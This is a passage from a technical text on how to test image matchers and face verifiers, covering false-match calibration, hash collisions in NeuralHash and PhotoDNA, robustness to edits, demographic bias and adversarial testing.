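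Khazem measured this unevenness for eight combinations of a network and an image collection. At a false-match rate of one in 10,000, ζ₁ was between 4.9 and 76 times α². With those values, the formula shows that the 50 million pairs from 10,000 identities give as much information as 330,000 to 4.6 million independent pairs. The unevenness grew in every combination as the false-match rate fell from one in 100 to one in 10,000, so the pair count is most misleading for strict thresholds.

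### Controlling false matches by counting identities

The usual way to set a threshold is to compare all pairs in a calibration set, a labelled collection kept for this purpose, and choose the value that only a fraction α of the different-identity pairs pass. Khazem proves a limit on what any threshold computed from such a set can guarantee. The difficulty again comes from hubs, which are identities that resemble many others.

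Suppose a tester calibrates a matcher on 1,000 identities and then uses it to compare two new ones. Suppose also that exactly one of the 1,002 is a hub, meaning that it scores above some level against everybody. The chance that the hub is in the new pair is 2 in 1,002. When it is, the calibration set contains no sign of it, and any threshold below that level produces a false match. To guarantee a false-match rate of one in 100,000 whether or not a hub exists, the tester can set the threshold below that level for at most 0.5 per cent of hub-free calibration sets. The threshold must therefore be very strict nearly all the time, even when no hub exists.

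The paper's alternative, COVE, also compares the new images with the calibration images. For example, a new pair and three calibration images, each of a different identity, form ten pairs: the new pair, three calibration pairs, and six pairs that combine a new image with a calibration image. COVE ranks all ten by similarity. For a false-match rate of 10 per cent, it accepts the new pair only if that pair is the most similar of the ten.

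The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the two new images show different identities, and all five images were drawn in the same way, then each of the ten pairs is equally likely to rank first, so the new pair has at most a one in ten chance of ranking first. The argument doesn't require the pairs to be independent. A hub in the new pair will probably also resemble the calibration images, which pushes the new pair down the ranking.

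With m calibration identities there are N = (m + 2)(m + 1)/2 pairs, and COVE can accept a pair only at false-match rates of 1/N or higher. For 1,000 identities, 1/N is about one in 500,000. With the same identities, a valid fixed threshold that uses each calibration image in only one pair cannot accept anything at a false-match rate below one in 501.

Khazem tested COVE with eight networks on six collections, including birds, cars, clothes and landmarks. In 903 comparisons of the actual false-match rate with the exact rate the theory predicts, the median ratio was 1.001, and none of the deviations was statistically significant. The usual threshold, set from all pairs, produced up to 2.87 times as many false matches as intended. A stricter method, which treats the pairs as independent and adds a 95 per cent safety bound, should fail for 5 per cent of calibration sets. It failed for a median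 of 8 per cent with 30 or fewer identities, and for 42 per cent with 3,000 or more. The failure rate rose because the bound tightened with the number of pairs, while the real uncertainty depended on the number of identities.

A tester who wants to keep an ordinary threshold can use the identity bootstrap, which resamples identities instead of pairs. It draws identities at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the threshold. Khazem did this 200 times per calibration set and used the strict end of the resulting thresholds. The method failed for a median of 6 per cent of calibration sets when the pairs contained at least ten expected errors, but for 99 per cent when they contained less than one.

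COVE is a new decision rule and does not measure the error rate of a matcher already deployed with a fixed threshold. Guaranteeing a false-match rate of one in a million takes about 1,400 calibration identities. By the same formula, one in 50 billion would take about 316,000, all different and drawn in the same way as the identities the matcher will be used on. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, while an operator usually has only one. In the experiments, the false-match rate exceeded its target for a median of 46 per cent of individual sets.

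The guarantee also does not cover false non-matches. On a collection of online products, with 1,000 identities and a target of one in 100,000, COVE accepted only 6 to 10 per cent of genuine pairs. A threshold chosen with knowledge of the whole population did about as well, so the networks were too weak for such a strict target. The paper did not test faces or database searches, the main uses of the matchers described earlier.

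### Extrapolating from the tail

When a sample contains too few errors to estimate their rate by counting, a tester can fit a curve to the observed distances and use it to estimate how often much smaller distances occur. *A Framework for Improving the Performance of Verification Algorithms* (Arandelović, 2014) does this for faces. With 5,000 comparisons and a target of 0.5 per cent, only 25 comparisons lie beyond the threshold. The rest are too far from the threshold to help much in setting it, unless a formula relates them to the tail of the distribution.

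The formula treats each face as a point in a space of 15 to 22 dimensions, a range taken from earlier research on faces, and assumes that the points follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. The squared distances from one person to everybody else then follow a non-central chi-squared distribution. A program fits this distribution to that person's distances and calculates the threshold for the desired false-match rate. Each person gets their own threshold because somebody with a common appearance needs a stricter one than somebody who looks unusual.

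Arandelović tried this on videos of 100 people, with seven sequences of each person in different lighting. The study used one sequence per person to set the thresholds and the others to test them. The table gives the false-match rates on the test sequences.

| Target | One threshold for everyone, from the data | Personal thresholds, from the data | Personal thresholds, from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
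| 0.50% | 1.52% | 0.02% | 0.91% |
| 0.25% | 0.79% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| 0.10% | 0.36% | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| 0.05% | 0.19% | 0.00% | 0.06% |

The personal thresholds set without the curve were much too strict, as expected when each rested on only 99 distances and the target was 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. The fitted curve did best throughout. But the experiment tested it only down to one in 2,000, with the same 100 people in both halves. A tester who needs one in a billion would have to extrapolate the curve by about six more orders of magnitude.

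An error rate extrapolated from measured distances is reliable only if the tail follows the same pattern as the rest, and it may not. For example, most distances between different people come from ordinary strangers, but many of the smallest may come from identical twins. Image hashes show the problem more clearly. Unrelated images should differ in about half their bits, so modelling a 96-bit hash such as NeuralHash as 96 independent coin tosses can fit the middle of the distribution but badly underestimate collisions. Under that model, two unrelated images have identical hashes with a probability of about one in 8 × 10²⁸, which makes a collision practically impossible even among a quadrillion pairs. Roboflow found two NeuralHash collisions in ImageNet, which contains fewer pairs than that.

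Another kind of extrapolation combines the error rates of two matchers. If each makes a false match once in 250,000 comparisons, and the operator requires both to agree, multiplication gives one in 62.5 billion. This is correct only if the two matchers fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. A nearly blank photograph, for example, might cause two quite different matchers to fail for the same reason.

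### The 1993 argument about very reliable software

Butler and Finelli of NASA studied software whose failure can kill people, such as flight controls. A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Observing one failure would take an average of over a million years when testing one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A good estimate would need far more than one failure.

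Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how long a system will probably keep working. They start with an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate and sees the system run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for at least another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore 50%, and reaching the same chance for a billion hours takes a billion hours without failure. The same formula works if the observer counts comparisons instead of hours.

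An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can do better. In a simple version of their formula, this prior belief adds a number b to the hours of testing, and the probability becomes

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t).

After only a thousand hours of testing, b must be 999,000 to justify a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior belief, not the test.

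Part of this argument does not apply to matchers. Flight software has to run in real time, but a matcher can make millions of comparisons in minutes. In one of Butler and Finelli's calculations for such cases, a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs 16 days of testing instead of a million years. They add that somebody must still determine whether each answer is right. People can check for false matches if the matcher flags only a few pairs. But a tester who relies on labels instead needs labels with fewer mistakes than the matcher makes, and human labellers are unlikely to be wrong only once in 50 billion pairs.

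Revisiting their article in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) also argued that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the testing program and the source of the correct answers had become more important. Khazem reports that an early version of the testing program picked images uniformly at random. This gave too much weight to identities with many images and broke the assumption behind the guarantee, a fault that more trials would not have fixed.

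The remaining hope is to find a sound basis for strong prior belief, for example in experience with similar systems. If all n systems produced by a development method were acceptable, and the observer started with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next one will be acceptable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even after ten successes out of ten, the next system has a one in 12 chance of being unacceptable. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that anyone could measure how similar two pieces of software are. Retraining a neural matcher changes its weights, so it is hard to know how much of the old version's record applies to the new one.

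Another source is evidence that the system contains no faults, which could come from a mathematical proof. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called this evidence for a "probability of perfection" and wrote that acknowledging it would help in various situations, for example with systems that stay in service for a long time. A simple program that counts differing bits might well be perfect, but a perceptual hash cannot be, because some different images must share a code. Prior evidence about a neural matcher therefore has to be about how rare its errors are, which is much harder to establish without testing.

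Measurement is still useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed numerical limits that others have attributed to them. What a test can establish depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required. For a matcher, testing can readily establish error rates such as one in 10,000. Establishing a rate of one in 50 billion might be possible for somebody with hundreds of billions of suitable images, but no published test of PhotoDNA comes close.

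### How an estimate goes out of date

Even a large and careful test measures the error rate only for the kind of inputs it contained. For example, Khazem used six of the 12 broad product categories in one collection for calibration and the other six for testing. COVE's false-match rate then ranged from 0.33 to 2.48 times its target. On the same products, the median rate was 0.40 times the target with one network and 1.47 times with another, so an operator can't allow for a new population by adding a standard safety factor. Error rates can also differ between groups of people within one population, and an overall average doesn't show this.

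Tuning the threshold on the test data is a different problem because it can make the measured error rate too low. Suppose a tester takes 3,000 independent different-person pairs and sets the threshold just below the smallest distance among them. The matcher then makes no false matches on these pairs, but only because the tester chose the threshold to exclude them. A new pair is as likely as any of the 3,000 to be the closest of all 3,001, so the average false-match rate on new pairs is about 0.033 per cent.

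Trying several matchers and keeping the best is worse, because it also invalidates the 3/n rule. A matcher with a true false-match rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of producing no false matches on 3,000 pairs. If a developer tries 20 such matchers with independent results, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will produce none. A developer who then reports only that matcher will wrongly claim 95 per cent confidence that its false-match rate is at most 0.1 per cent.

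Both problems show up when the tester runs the finished matcher, with its threshold fixed, on new data. In Arandelović's experiment, the single threshold taken from the training distances let through 3.0 to 3.8 times the intended number of false matches on new sequences. The lighting had also changed, so tuning may not explain all of the excess. The tester can judge whether a difference is more than chance by comparing it with the expected random error. If the estimated rate is one in 10,000, then 100,000 new independent pairs should produce about ten false matches. Twenty-five would be very strong evidence against the estimate, because chance alone would produce 25 or more in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests.

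This check fails for very low rates, because 100,000 new pairs will almost certainly contain no false matches whether the true rate is one in a billion or one in ten million. The tester can still compare distances using a looser threshold. If 1 per cent of the original different-person pairs fell within it and 3 per cent of the new ones do, the population has changed and the old estimate is no longer safe. Once the matcher is in service, an operator who reviews every declared match will notice if false matches become more common. Nobody reviews missed copies, so the false non-match rate can rise unnoticed for years unless somebody keeps testing the matcher on pairs with known answers.

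## Finding the inputs on which the matcher fails

An overall error rate doesn't show which inputs cause the errors. A matcher may handle landscapes almost perfectly but often confuse one portrait with another, and a tester whose sample contains few portraits will not notice. The tester can instead collect many inputs of one kind and check whether the matcher does worse on them. This can show that some kinds of picture carry a much higher risk of error than average, but it does not estimate the error rate in service.

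### Where to look

A tester can split a collection by subject and repeat the same test on each part, or degrade the same pictures in steps, for instance by adding blur, until errors appear. A tester can also sort the pairs by distance and look at the closest ones. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) compared 600 randomly chosen photographs with the rest of a collection of 160,000. The closest pair, at a distance of 50, was a colour photograph and a black-and-white version of it, which is a correct match. The next pair, at 221, looked like two shots from one series, and was followed by pictures of giraffes that had moved their heads between shots.

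Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) later found the same kind of pair when they tested matchers on collections of up to 98,985 images in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. Near-copies in a product catalogue accounted for most of the false matches. Whether such pairs are errors depends on which property the tester is checking.

For perceptual hashes, a tester can look for warning signs before finding any failure. If the n bits of a hash are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the share of bits that differ between two unrelated images has a standard deviation of

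σ = 1/(2√n).

If the 96 bits of a NeuralHash code were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the fraction of bits that differ between two random photographs would have a standard deviation of 0.051. McKeown and Buchanan measured 0.060 on about 50 million random pairs from a set of a million Flickr photographs, which is the spread expected from 69 independent bits. By the same measure, PDQ, a hand-designed 256-bit hash from Facebook, is equivalent to about 243 independent bits. Wavehash, a simpler hand-designed 64-bit hash, is equivalent to only 16, and it gave the same code to 5,527 of the million photographs.

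This check uses the middle of the distribution, where most pairs lie. Collisions happen in the tail, which can be much worse.

### Six sets of 202,599 images

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel carried out the most thorough published search for natural collisions in NeuralHash. They used a set of photographs without people, a set of celebrity faces, and four blurred versions of the celebrity set, three with light, moderate or heavy blur and one with only the face region blurred. They chose faces because abuse images and ordinary phone photographs often contain them, and added blur because people who share abuse images may blur faces to hide the perpetrators.

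The researchers hashed all 202,599 images in each set and inspected those that shared a hash. They also hashed 30,000 images from each set and recorded how often each of the 96 bits was 1.

| Image set | Bits equal to 1 in under 35% or over 65% of images | False collisions | Hashes before the first one | Effective length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Faces, unblurred | 30 | 12 | About 70,000 (2^16.1) | 30.7 |
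| Faces, light blur | 39 | 12 | About 38,000 (2^15.2) | 30.6 |
| Only the face blurred | 49 | 6 | About 70,000 (2^16.1) | 31.9 |
| Faces, medium blur | 51 | 126 | About 6,200 (2^12.6) | 27.2 |
| Faces, heavy blur | 61 | 270 | About 3,100 (2^11.6) | 26.0 |

The 12 collisions among unblurred faces involve 24 images. Among heavily blurred faces, 588 images share a hash with a different picture, and in two cases, five different pictures share one hash. An ideal 96-bit hash would produce its first collision after about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) images.

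Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Apple reproduced all of their results, acknowledged the issues and was looking for solutions. They had extracted the network from iPhone software and converted it to run on other machines, and a faulty conversion could have caused collisions that no iPhone would produce. Apple's reproduction makes that very unlikely, but it does not show how often collisions would occur among the photographs that people upload.

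The researchers also describe their work as the first to demonstrate exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, but Roboflow had published two in 2021, one between a nail and a ski and one between a hatchet and a nematode worm. These pictures contain no faces, so pictures without people can collide, despite the empty row in the table.

### How 96 bits come to work like 31

A set of N images contains about N²/2 pairs, so collisions appear much sooner than one might expect from the number of possible hashes. This is the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. Even an ideal 96-bit hash needs only about 2⁴⁸ images for a collision, not 2⁹⁶. The collisions among faces appear earlier than that, so they must come from the hash itself.

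One cause is bias. If a bit equals 1 with probability p, two unrelated images agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a fair bit this is 50 per cent, and for a bit that equals 1 in 80 per cent of images it is 68 per cent. If the bits are independent, the chance that two whole hashes agree is the product over all the bits:

P = ∏ (pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)²).

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel put the measured frequencies into this formula. For pictures without people, the expected number of hashes before the first collision falls only slightly, from 2^48 to 2^47.8. For unblurred faces it falls to 2^43.5, or about 12 trillion. But the first collision came after 70,000 hashes, so bias explains only a small part of the problem. Even if each of the 96 bits took one value 80% of the time, the hash would still resist collisions as well as 53 fair bits.

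The rest has to come from dependence, where the value of one bit helps to predict another. Suppose a 96-bit hash consists of 32 groups of three bits, and the bits in each group are always equal. Each bit may be 1 exactly half the time, so a test for bias would not detect the problem. But the hash can take only 2³² values, so the first collision should come after about 82,000 images.

The researchers looked for dependence by counting how often each pair of bits had equal values. Independent fair bits should agree about half the time. The rate of agreement fell outside 40 to 60 per cent for 0.22 per cent of bit pairs on pictures without people, 14 per cent on unblurred faces and 48 per cent on heavily blurred ones. These figures reflect both bias and dependence, because two independent bits that each equal 1 in 80 per cent of images will agree 68 per cent of the time. The collisions are better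 evidence of dependence, since they came far earlier than bias alone would explain.

The geometry of NeuralHash suggests why faces do this. Each bit records which side of a hyperplane the embedding lies on. If the embeddings of all portraits point in roughly the same direction, nearly all of them will lie on one side of many hyperplanes, and those bits will be biased. If the embeddings also differ in only a few directions, the hyperplanes that do separate them will do so in similar ways, and those bits will depend on each other. Blur removes some of the remaining differences. The researchers did not test this explanation on the embeddings.

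The effective length in the table is the length of an ideal hash that would produce as many collisions as the researchers observed. If q of N images share a hash with a different picture, it is approximately

n′ ≈ −log₂(q/N²).

With 24 images out of 202,599, this gives 30.7 bits. An ideal hash of that length would first collide after about 52,000 images on average, which fits the observed 70,000. To check the model further, the researchers counted collisions on 56 randomly chosen bits of each hash, where collisions are more common. The counts followed the predicted curve.

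A hash's effective length applies only to the kind of picture on which it was measured. Roboflow searched 1.43 million ImageNet images and reported two false collisions in two trillion pairs. That total counts each pair twice, so the rate is two in about one trillion, which corresponds to an effective length of 39 bits. By this estimate, celebrity faces are about 300 times as likely to collide as ImageNet's general mix of pictures, but with only two ImageNet collisions, the true ratio could easily be several times larger or smaller.

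### Rates per image and per comparison

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent for unblurred faces, meaning that 24 of the 202,599 images in the set collided with a different image. This rate depends on the size of the set, because each image had 202,598 others to collide with. The rate per comparison is about 6 in 10 billion, from 12 collisions in 20.5 billion pairs.

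They estimate that, with the same hash, 0.06 per cent of unblurred faces would collide in a set of one million, 0.55 per cent in a set of 10 million and 5.5 per cent in a set of 100 million. An operator's false match rate therefore depends on the size of the database. With a million entries, about one upload in 1,700 would falsely match, provided that the uploads and the database both consisted of portraits like these.

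The researchers conclude that both NeuralHash and PhotoDNA miss the old requirement of one error in 50 billion by many orders of magnitude. If the requirement means one error in 50 billion comparisons, NeuralHash still clearly misses it on unblurred faces, but only by a factor of about 29.

For PhotoDNA, only the results at a threshold of 175 clearly miss the requirement. The single false match at 150 is too little evidence of a miss, because a matcher with an error rate of one in 50 billion independent comparisons would have a 34 per cent chance of producing at least one false match in a test of this size.

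Their argument from Meta's published figures is weaker. Meta reported a false-positive rate of 0.12 per cent after appeals in 2024, and the researchers find this consistent with their projections for PhotoDNA. But Meta calculates that rate after people have reviewed and appealed decisions, so it may not measure the same thing as collisions in a set of portraits.

The choice of pictures also limits the conclusions. The celebrity set consists mostly of frontal portraits, and more than 70 per cent of the images show white people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that have access to abuse images for help, but had received no positive reply when they submitted the paper. They accept that error rates on real abuse images may be somewhat lower. The study shows that NeuralHash is much weaker on one common kind of picture than the length of its hash suggests. An operator would need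 data on its own pictures to know how often this weakness affects them.

### The same weakness without a neural network

PhotoDNA has no learned weights, yet at a threshold of 175 it made 32 false matches on the unblurred faces, compared with NeuralHash's 12. Its hash stores edge strengths as 144 numbers from 0 to 255. Steinebach found that these numbers are also unevenly distributed. Across 160,000 photographs they averaged 64, compared with 127.5 for an even spread, and they tended to be higher in the middle of the picture than at the edges. Portraits with a face in the middle and a plain background probably produce even more similar hashes.

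Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel put PhotoDNA's effective length at about 34 bits at a threshold of 150 and 29 at 175, compared with a full length of 1,152. The comparison is a little unfair because a matcher with a threshold above zero is designed to accept many different codes as equivalent. Its effective length would be below its full length even if every bit were fair and independent.

The thresholds come from Steinebach, who recommended 150 to 175 as a compromise after finding no false matches below 200. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found a false match at a distance of 144. The two results are compatible, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present theirs as a contradiction. Steinebach's larger test made about 96 million comparisons. At the rate that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured for a threshold of 175, a test of that size would produce 0.15 false matches on average, so it would usually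 find none. Steinebach also warned that a service checking billions of images a day might need a lower threshold.

### Missed copies

The same study reports that NeuralHash missed 64.7 per cent of the similar pictures among the unblurred faces, but its counts, 1,559 correct matches out of 4,629, give a miss rate of 66.3 per cent. Either figure is alarming for a system meant to recognise copies, though both depend on two choices.

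One choice was to count only identical hashes as matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that Apple's documents also take near-matches into account, which would reduce the number of missed copies. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) instead describes Apple's original design as a search for exact matches, with no distance function. Apple's stated aim of giving similar images the same hash supports this description, so exact matching seems a fair test of the 2021 design. An operator could still accept near-matches. The 2022 paper does so with a threshold of 0.1, which allows up to nine of the 96 bits to differ, and reports a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

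The other choice was to treat very close poses as pictures that should match. Results for PhotoDNA show how much such choices matter. At a threshold of 150, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that it missed 24.1 per cent of similar pictures, while Steinebach found that it missed only about 1.3 per cent of copies after compression or resizing. One result doesn't refute the other, because they cover different populations. To measure how well a matcher recognises copies, a tester needs copies whose origin is certain, and it is easiest to make them.

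### Compression, cropping and rotation

McKeown and Buchanan did this with 250,000 photographs from Flickr. They applied seven ordinary edits to each and compared the hashes before and after. The table gives their results for NeuralHash, with distances converted to bits.

| Edit | Average number of bits changed | Identical hashes | Largest number of bits changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge by half | 0.3 | 73.6% | 14 |
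| Compress to JPEG quality 30 | 0.8 | 49.2% | 32 |
| Add a logo and text in a corner | 5.3 | 3.7% | 55 |
| Crop 5% from every side | 5.8 | 1.2% | 45 |
| Add a black border | 7.3 | 0.4% | 51 |
| Shrink to a Windows thumbnail | 7.8 | 1.0% | 46 |
| Mirror | 27.1 | 0.1% | 67 |

With exact matching, NeuralHash misses half of the strongly compressed copies and almost all of the cropped ones. Apple had said that slight cropping should leave the hash unchanged. A threshold of nine bits would match most of the cropped copies but few of the mirrored ones.

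The other hashes did worse on several of these edits. Cropping changed about 83 of PDQ's 256 bits on average, and mirroring left PDQ's hashes as far apart as those of unrelated pictures. McKeown and Buchanan judged NeuralHash the least affected overall. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) also ranks NeuralHash as more robust than PDQ and PhotoDNA. All three withstood compression and resizing but failed on filtering and rotation.

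PhotoDNA's recognition rate falls quickly as more of a photograph is cropped. Steinebach resized 2,000 photographs so that their longer side was 400 pixels, then removed rows from the top and columns from the left. With one row and one column removed, PhotoDNA still recognised 98.7 per cent of the copies at a threshold of 150. With nine of each removed, it recognised 16 per cent, and with 19 it recognised none. In a second collection, where most photographs had a longer side of 640 pixels, it recognised about 87 per cent after the nine-row crop, so the effect of removing a given number of pixels depends heavily on the size of the picture.

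*PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) found PDQ nearly perfect on resized and converted images but much worse on rotated and cropped ones. It argues that rotation and cropping should count as attacks because they alter the material so much that the likely purpose is to avoid detection. This is hard to accept for small crops, since people often trim photographs and take screenshots, and a matcher that misses those copies fails in ordinary use.

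One remedy is to also store hashes of the rotated and mirrored versions. There are eight combinations of quarter turns and mirroring, so this can multiply both the number of comparisons and the expected number of false matches by eight. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* found that the extra hashes would also require changing the threshold substantially. For neural matchers, the usual remedy is to include edited pictures in the training data. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* suggests this but does not test it.

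Newer neural matchers still miss many edited copies when the limit on false matches is strict. Kazempourradi and colleagues allowed one false match in 10 million comparisons and applied dozens of different edits. The best copy detector recognised 75.5 per cent of the edited images, and DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, recognised 65.0 per cent.

### Faces that a verifier confuses

In face verification, a tester can split the data by the people in the pictures. In *Explaining Bias in Deep Face Recognition via Image Characteristics*, Atzori, Fenu and Marras (2022) trained ten face networks on a collection roughly balanced between men and women and among people labelled Asian, Black and Caucasian. They tested each network on 4,804 other people from the same collection and 449 people from a second one.

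When the threshold allowed 1 per cent false matches, the best network missed 5 per cent of genuine pairs in the first collection and 52 per cent in the second. At 0.1 per cent false matches, it missed 12 and 73 per cent. The second collection has about 300 pictures of each person, compared with six in the first, so it probably varies more in pose, age and lighting. These networks were trained on only 111,503 pictures, compared with more than 100 million for FaceNet, and their error rates are much higher than a commercial system's should be. But the tenfold rise at the 1 per cent rate shows that a good result on one collection guarantees little about results on another.

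Comparing groups of people by one attribute at a time can be misleading. Atzori and colleagues found that patterns for a single attribute, such as gender, often disappeared or reversed when they looked at gender and ethnicity together. In an invented example, a matcher misses 10, 6 and 2 per cent of women's genuine pairs in three ethnic groups of equal size, and 4 per cent of men's in each. Overall it misses 6 per cent of women's pairs and 4 per cent of men's, so it seems worse for women, but in the third group its miss rate is twice as high for men.

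The researchers also linked the differences between groups to features of the pictures, including make-up, facial hair, accessories, head angle and image distortion. The matcher may do worse on one group because that group's photographs are more often blurred or taken from the side. A different software service estimated many of these features, and its mistakes could also affect the analysis.

Splitting the data also makes rare errors harder to measure. Six groups drawn from 4,804 people have about 800 people each, and the study used 50 different-person pairs for each person, or about 40,000 pairs per group. At NIST's limit of 0.01 per cent for the false match rate, each group would produce an average of four false matches, too few to reliably detect even a twofold difference between two groups.

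False matches between identical twins are an extreme example of errors that barely change the average. Suppose that a test includes 10,000 people, among them 20 pairs of identical twins, and that the matcher accepts every twin as the other. The 10,000 people form about 50 million pairs, so the twins add only 4 false matches per 10 million comparisons, while the NIST limit is 1,000. The matcher can easily pass, although each of these 40 people could unlock their twin's phone every time. A tester has to recruit twins deliberately to measure this failure.

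Unrelated lookalikes cause more trouble in searches than in one-to-one checks. At a false-match rate of one in 10,000, searching a database of a million faces for somebody who isn't in it returns about 100 strangers. These are the strangers the matcher scores as most similar to that person, so a human reviewer may find them hard to rule out.

### One photograph on two devices

A neural matcher can also produce different hashes for the same image on different devices. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, quotes the developer who extracted NeuralHash and published instructions for running it. He warned that his hashes might differ by a few bits from those of an iPhone, and that different iPhone and iPad models produce slightly different hashes anyway.

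The cause is rounding. Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, the numbers closest to 10,000,000 are 9,999,999 and 10,000,001. Adding 0.4 to 10,000,000 therefore gives 10,000,000 again, and so does adding another 0.4. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 10,000,000 gives 10,000,001. Different chips divide the same long sums among their processing units differently, so their results can differ in the last digits.

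Small numerical differences between devices are harmless in most software. A user on Apple's developer forum reported that a standard matrix-inversion function gave different results on different Mac models, and the reply was that Apple does not guarantee identical numerical results across devices. But in NeuralHash, a tiny difference can flip a bit whose weighted sum is close to zero, and exact matching would then miss a perfect copy of a known photograph.

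Such differences can also arise before the network runs. Kazempourradi and colleagues used x86 and ARM processors, the two most common families, to run programs that read invisible watermarks, and got different bits for some images. They traced this to colour conversion during image preparation. A matcher that prepares its images in the same way could have the same problem. A tester can check this by running the matcher on the same set of photographs on every supported device and counting the bits that differ.

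### Which failures a tester could have predicted

A tester can predict many of a hand-designed matcher's failures from its method alone. PhotoDNA assigns its numbers to fixed parts of the picture and never rotates it to a standard position, so a rotated or mirrored copy gets a different hash. Steinebach cites a note from Microsoft that an update available in 2023 handles both. Blockhash compares the brightness of blocks and is known to work poorly on pictures with plain backgrounds. When McKeown and Buchanan hashed a million photographs with it, they found two groups, each of more than 50 photographs with the same hash.

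A neural matcher offers fewer such clues. Its training may suggest a weakness, such as when it included no mirrored pictures, and rounding errors are predictable in any network that turns small sums into bits. A tester could also have suspected faces after looking at the bits of 30,000 hashes. But that check would have badly underestimated the number of collisions, and it did not rank the sets correctly. The set with only the faces blurred had more biased bits than the unblurred set but half as many collisions, although with only 6 and 12 collisions the difference may be due to chance.

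Individual failures are harder still to predict. Strong compression changes less than one bit of NeuralHash on average, but it changed 32 bits for at least one of the 250,000 Flickr photographs. The published design gives a tester no reason to expect that images of a nail and a ski would collide. Hand-designed hashes can also fail unexpectedly. The ISCC code is a standard hash computed from a small grey copy of the picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that adding invisible watermarks moved it past its match threshold for 62 per cent of the images they tested.

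Updates can change a matcher's failures without notice. Around the end of 2023, Apple replaced the NeuralHash files on Macs with a version that uses less precise numbers, and gave no public explanation. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel repeated their search on the new version, they again found 12 collisions among unblurred faces and none among pictures without people. But collisions rose from 12 to 50 for lightly blurred faces, from 270 to more than 1,000 for heavily blurred ones, and from 6 to 90 for pictures with only the face blurred.

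## Testing the matcher under attack

In an attack test, the tester alters inputs to make the matcher fail. Random samples and ordinary edits can't replace this, because the altered inputs that fool a matcher may be too rare to find by chance.

### Why a search finds what random edits miss

NeuralHash sets each bit of its hash by the sign of a weighted sum. In a simplified, invented example, suppose one of these sums is 5 for some photograph, and raising any colour value by one level shifts the sum by 0.0001, up for some values and down for others. If a tester randomly moves each of the resized photograph's 388,800 values up or down one level, most of the shifts cancel out. The sum typically changes by about 0.0001 × √388,800, or 0.06, and the chance that it falls by 5 is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

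A tester who knows which way each value pushes the sum can make every shift lower it. Together the shifts lower the sum by 0.0001 × 388,800, or about 39, which flips the bit. Like the random edit, this one changes every value by one level and is invisible. In a real network, each value's effect depends on the others, so the effects don't simply add up, but chosen changes still have far more effect than random ones of the same size.

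If the tester tried a million random edits and saw no failure, the 3/n rule would correctly put the failure rate for random edits below three in a million. That bound doesn't apply to edits that an attacker chooses.

In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested NeuralHash, counting two pictures as a match if their hashes differed in at most 20 per cent of the bits. NeuralHash missed no copies under mild versions of seven ordinary edits, including random noise, but missed all 300 copies when the attacker had the network's weights.

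### What to settle beforehand

The outcome of an attack test depends heavily on its rules, so the tester has to set them before starting. Otherwise the tester can easily loosen them until an attack succeeds or tighten them until every attack fails.

A limit on queries does not stop attackers who may never query the target before the real attempt. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, describe two kinds. The first, which they list separately from white-box and black-box attackers, uses full access once to train a program that alters pictures, and needs no access afterwards. The second is a black-box attacker who prepares the altered picture on a different network and hopes that it will fool the target too.

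If the attacker sends queries, the tester has to decide how many to allow. An online service can count a user's attempts and block the account, but no one can count the attempts of an attacker who has their own copy of the matcher.

The tester also has to specify how much the attacker may change. For image copies, the limit is usually a perturbation radius under some norm. For faces, a norm can be misleading. Kilany and Mahfouz list masks, eyeglasses and replayed videos among the ways to fool a face verifier. Glasses change many pixel values by a large amount but look normal at a border gate, so a test that allows only tiny changes to each pixel would miss this attack.

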